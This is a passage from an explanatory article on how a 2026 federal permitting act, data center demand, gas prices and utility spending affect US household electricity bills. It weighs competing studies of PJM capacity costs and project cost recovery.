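| Generation | $1,000 | More power plants on the grid, cheaper gas delivery, safer wind permits | From 2027 for wind farms already under construction, later for new plants |
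| Transmission | $215 | Data centers pay more of the cost; better wires on existing lines | Probably from 2028 or 2029 |
| Local distribution | $570 | Very little | No clear date |

New long-distance lines add to the transmission charge but give customers access to cheaper power. Most lines planned under the new rules won't open until after 2035.

The data center charge could arrive sooner. FERC has 90 days to propose rules on sharing grid costs, EconoTimes reports, so a draft is due in early March 2027. Final rules and new utility rates will take longer. If the charge eventually cut the household's transmission costs by a tenth, it would save about $21 a year.

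The September bill also required wholesale markets to admit virtual power plants, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. These are groups of home batteries, thermostats and other small devices that one operator controls together. They need no new power lines, so they could add supply within a year or two of the rules taking effect.

The Act does least for distribution, where costs have grown quickly. According to the Energy Information Administration, utilities' yearly capital spending on local wires and equipment rose by 160% after inflation between 2003 and 2023, while their spending on producing power fell by 24%.

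### Have data centers raised prices?

Data centers have almost certainly raised electricity bills in the PJM region. PJM pays power plants to be available on the busiest days, at a price set by auction. That price was $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 and $270 for the next year. It reached $333, the most the rules allowed, for the year beginning in June 2027. A home that uses 3 kilowatts in the busiest hours would pay about $32 a year at the first price and $365 at the last. Many households will pay less because their utility owns power plants or bought capacity earlier.

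Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, recalculated the cost of the three capacity auctions held between July 2024 and December 2025 without data centers. In January 2026 it attributed $23.1 billion, about half the total cost, to data centers. For the December auction, it attributed $6.5 billion, or 40%. Some of the data center demand was only a forecast, so households may pay for data centers that never open. The monitor has also blamed PJM's market rules for part of the increase in auction costs.

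Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group reached an apparently opposite conclusion in October 2025. They found that between 2019 and 2024, inflation-adjusted electricity prices tended to fall in the states where demand grew most. A 10% increase in demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, equivalent to $63 a year for an average home, probably because new customers helped pay for the existing grid. But the study used the average price across all customers, which a data center on a low industrial rate can bring down without lowering anyone else's bill.

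Forecasts are more worrying. In July 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and North Carolina State universities projected that growth in data centers and cryptocurrency mining would raise the average cost of generating power by 8% nationally by 2030, and by more than 25% in parts of Virginia. Virginia's legislative auditors found in December 2024 that data centers were paying their fair share under existing rates, but they expected the industry's growth to add $14 to $37 to a typical Dominion household's monthly bill by 2040, before inflation.

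Timing explains much of the disagreement. The Berkeley data end in 2024, before the first big increase in PJM capacity prices reached customers in June 2025. Many grids also still had spare capacity in those years. Berkeley's result therefore describes the recent past well in most states, but it is a poor basis for predicting what will happen in Virginia in 2030.

The Act's data center charge doesn't cover capacity costs, because they are part of generation. The charge would shift about $3.5 billion a year nationally if Grid Strategies is right. The market monitor's $6.5 billion figure is nearly twice as much, for one year in one region. The Act can reduce capacity costs only by helping new supply open faster than demand grows.

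### Gas, storms and old equipment

Electricity prices have risen nationally for several other reasons. The average residential price rose 25% between 2020 and 2024, from 13.2 to 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, while consumer prices overall rose by about 21%.

Gas plants generate roughly 40% of US electricity and often set the wholesale price. The benchmark gas price rose from about $2.20 per MMBtu in 2024 to about $3.50 in 2025. That increase raises the cost of generating a megawatt-hour at an efficient gas plant by roughly $9, or 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

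In some states, fires and storms raise bills more than data centers do. Between 2019 and 2023, California regulators let the state's three largest utilities collect about $27 billion from customers for wildfire prevention and insurance. Utilities everywhere are also replacing equipment from the 1960s and 1970s at much higher prices. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found in 2025 that large transformers cost 77% more than in 2019. Faster federal permits won't address these causes of higher bills.

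Armstrong told Trapnell that electricity in the Northeast costs almost three times as much as in Oklahoma, and he blamed much of the difference on the region's refusal to let companies build. Pipeline shortages do raise winter prices in New England. But Oklahoma also has its own gas fields and some of the country's best wind, resources that easier permitting can't give Massachusetts.

### Why savings could be late or small

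*What the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Means* (2026), a paper from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy that Trapnell quotes, warns that permitting reform "does not guarantee lower energy bills for consumers". Customers can start paying for a project years before they get its full benefit. Suppose a $1 billion line saves customers $100 million a year in power costs, and its owner earns a 7% return and depreciates it over 40 years. FERC sometimes lets owners collect their return during construction, as in the first row.

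| Year | Customers pay | Customers save | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction, with $500 million spent | $35 million | $0 | $35 million loss |
| First year of operation | $95 million | $100 million | $5 million gain |
| Tenth year | $79 million | $100 million | $21 million gain |
| Twentieth year | $62 million | $100 million | $38 million gain |

Utilities also earn more when they build more, which gives them a reason to choose expensive projects. The Center for American Progress (2026) wants to change those incentives so that utilities build the most cost-effective projects. The Act mostly leaves the incentives to state commissions.

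Supporters answer that delay costs money too. McKinsey estimates that construction costs can rise by 24% to 30% over a project's timeline, largely because of inflation in wages and materials. Permitting obstacles could also make new renewable power 10% more expensive to build, according to PV Tech's *Federal permitting delays in the US could drive cost of renewable energy*. If the Act prevents some of these increases, the line in the example would cost less to build.

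Even a worthwhile transmission line can take a decade to build. Supporters of the law can point to Germany, which simplified its approval process and, according to Rhodium Group, approved 45% more kilometers of high-voltage line in 2025 than in 2024. That is encouraging, but developers still need workers, transformers and money to build the approved lines.

Equipment shortages may cancel out much of the time saved by faster permits, since buyers already wait years for large transformers and gas turbines. Supporters reply that companies can order earlier if they know when a permit will arrive. Developers seem to agree. In the survey that PV Tech describes, 72% wanted more predictable federal decisions, while only 12% asked for shorter timelines.

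Gas exports could cancel much of the saving. In one of Kolus and colleagues' scenarios, new pipelines lead to more exports, and gas prices rise temporarily in the 2030s. If gas plants set the electricity price in every hour, a gas price increase of 50 cents per MMBtu would add about $37 a year to the average household's bill, nearly as much as the $41 saving at the low end of their range. Supporters reply that the same pipelines bring gas to American customers more cheaply. The model partly supports this, since the average national bill still falls in every scenario, although prices rise in some states.

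The biggest risk is that demand grows faster than supply. Kolus and colleagues attribute 61% to 70% of the growth in electricity demand through 2035 to data centers, which can be built faster than power lines. Supporters say most of this demand will come with or without the Act, so blocking new supply would make the shortage worse. They are probably right, unless easier connections attract many more data centers, as Kircher expects.
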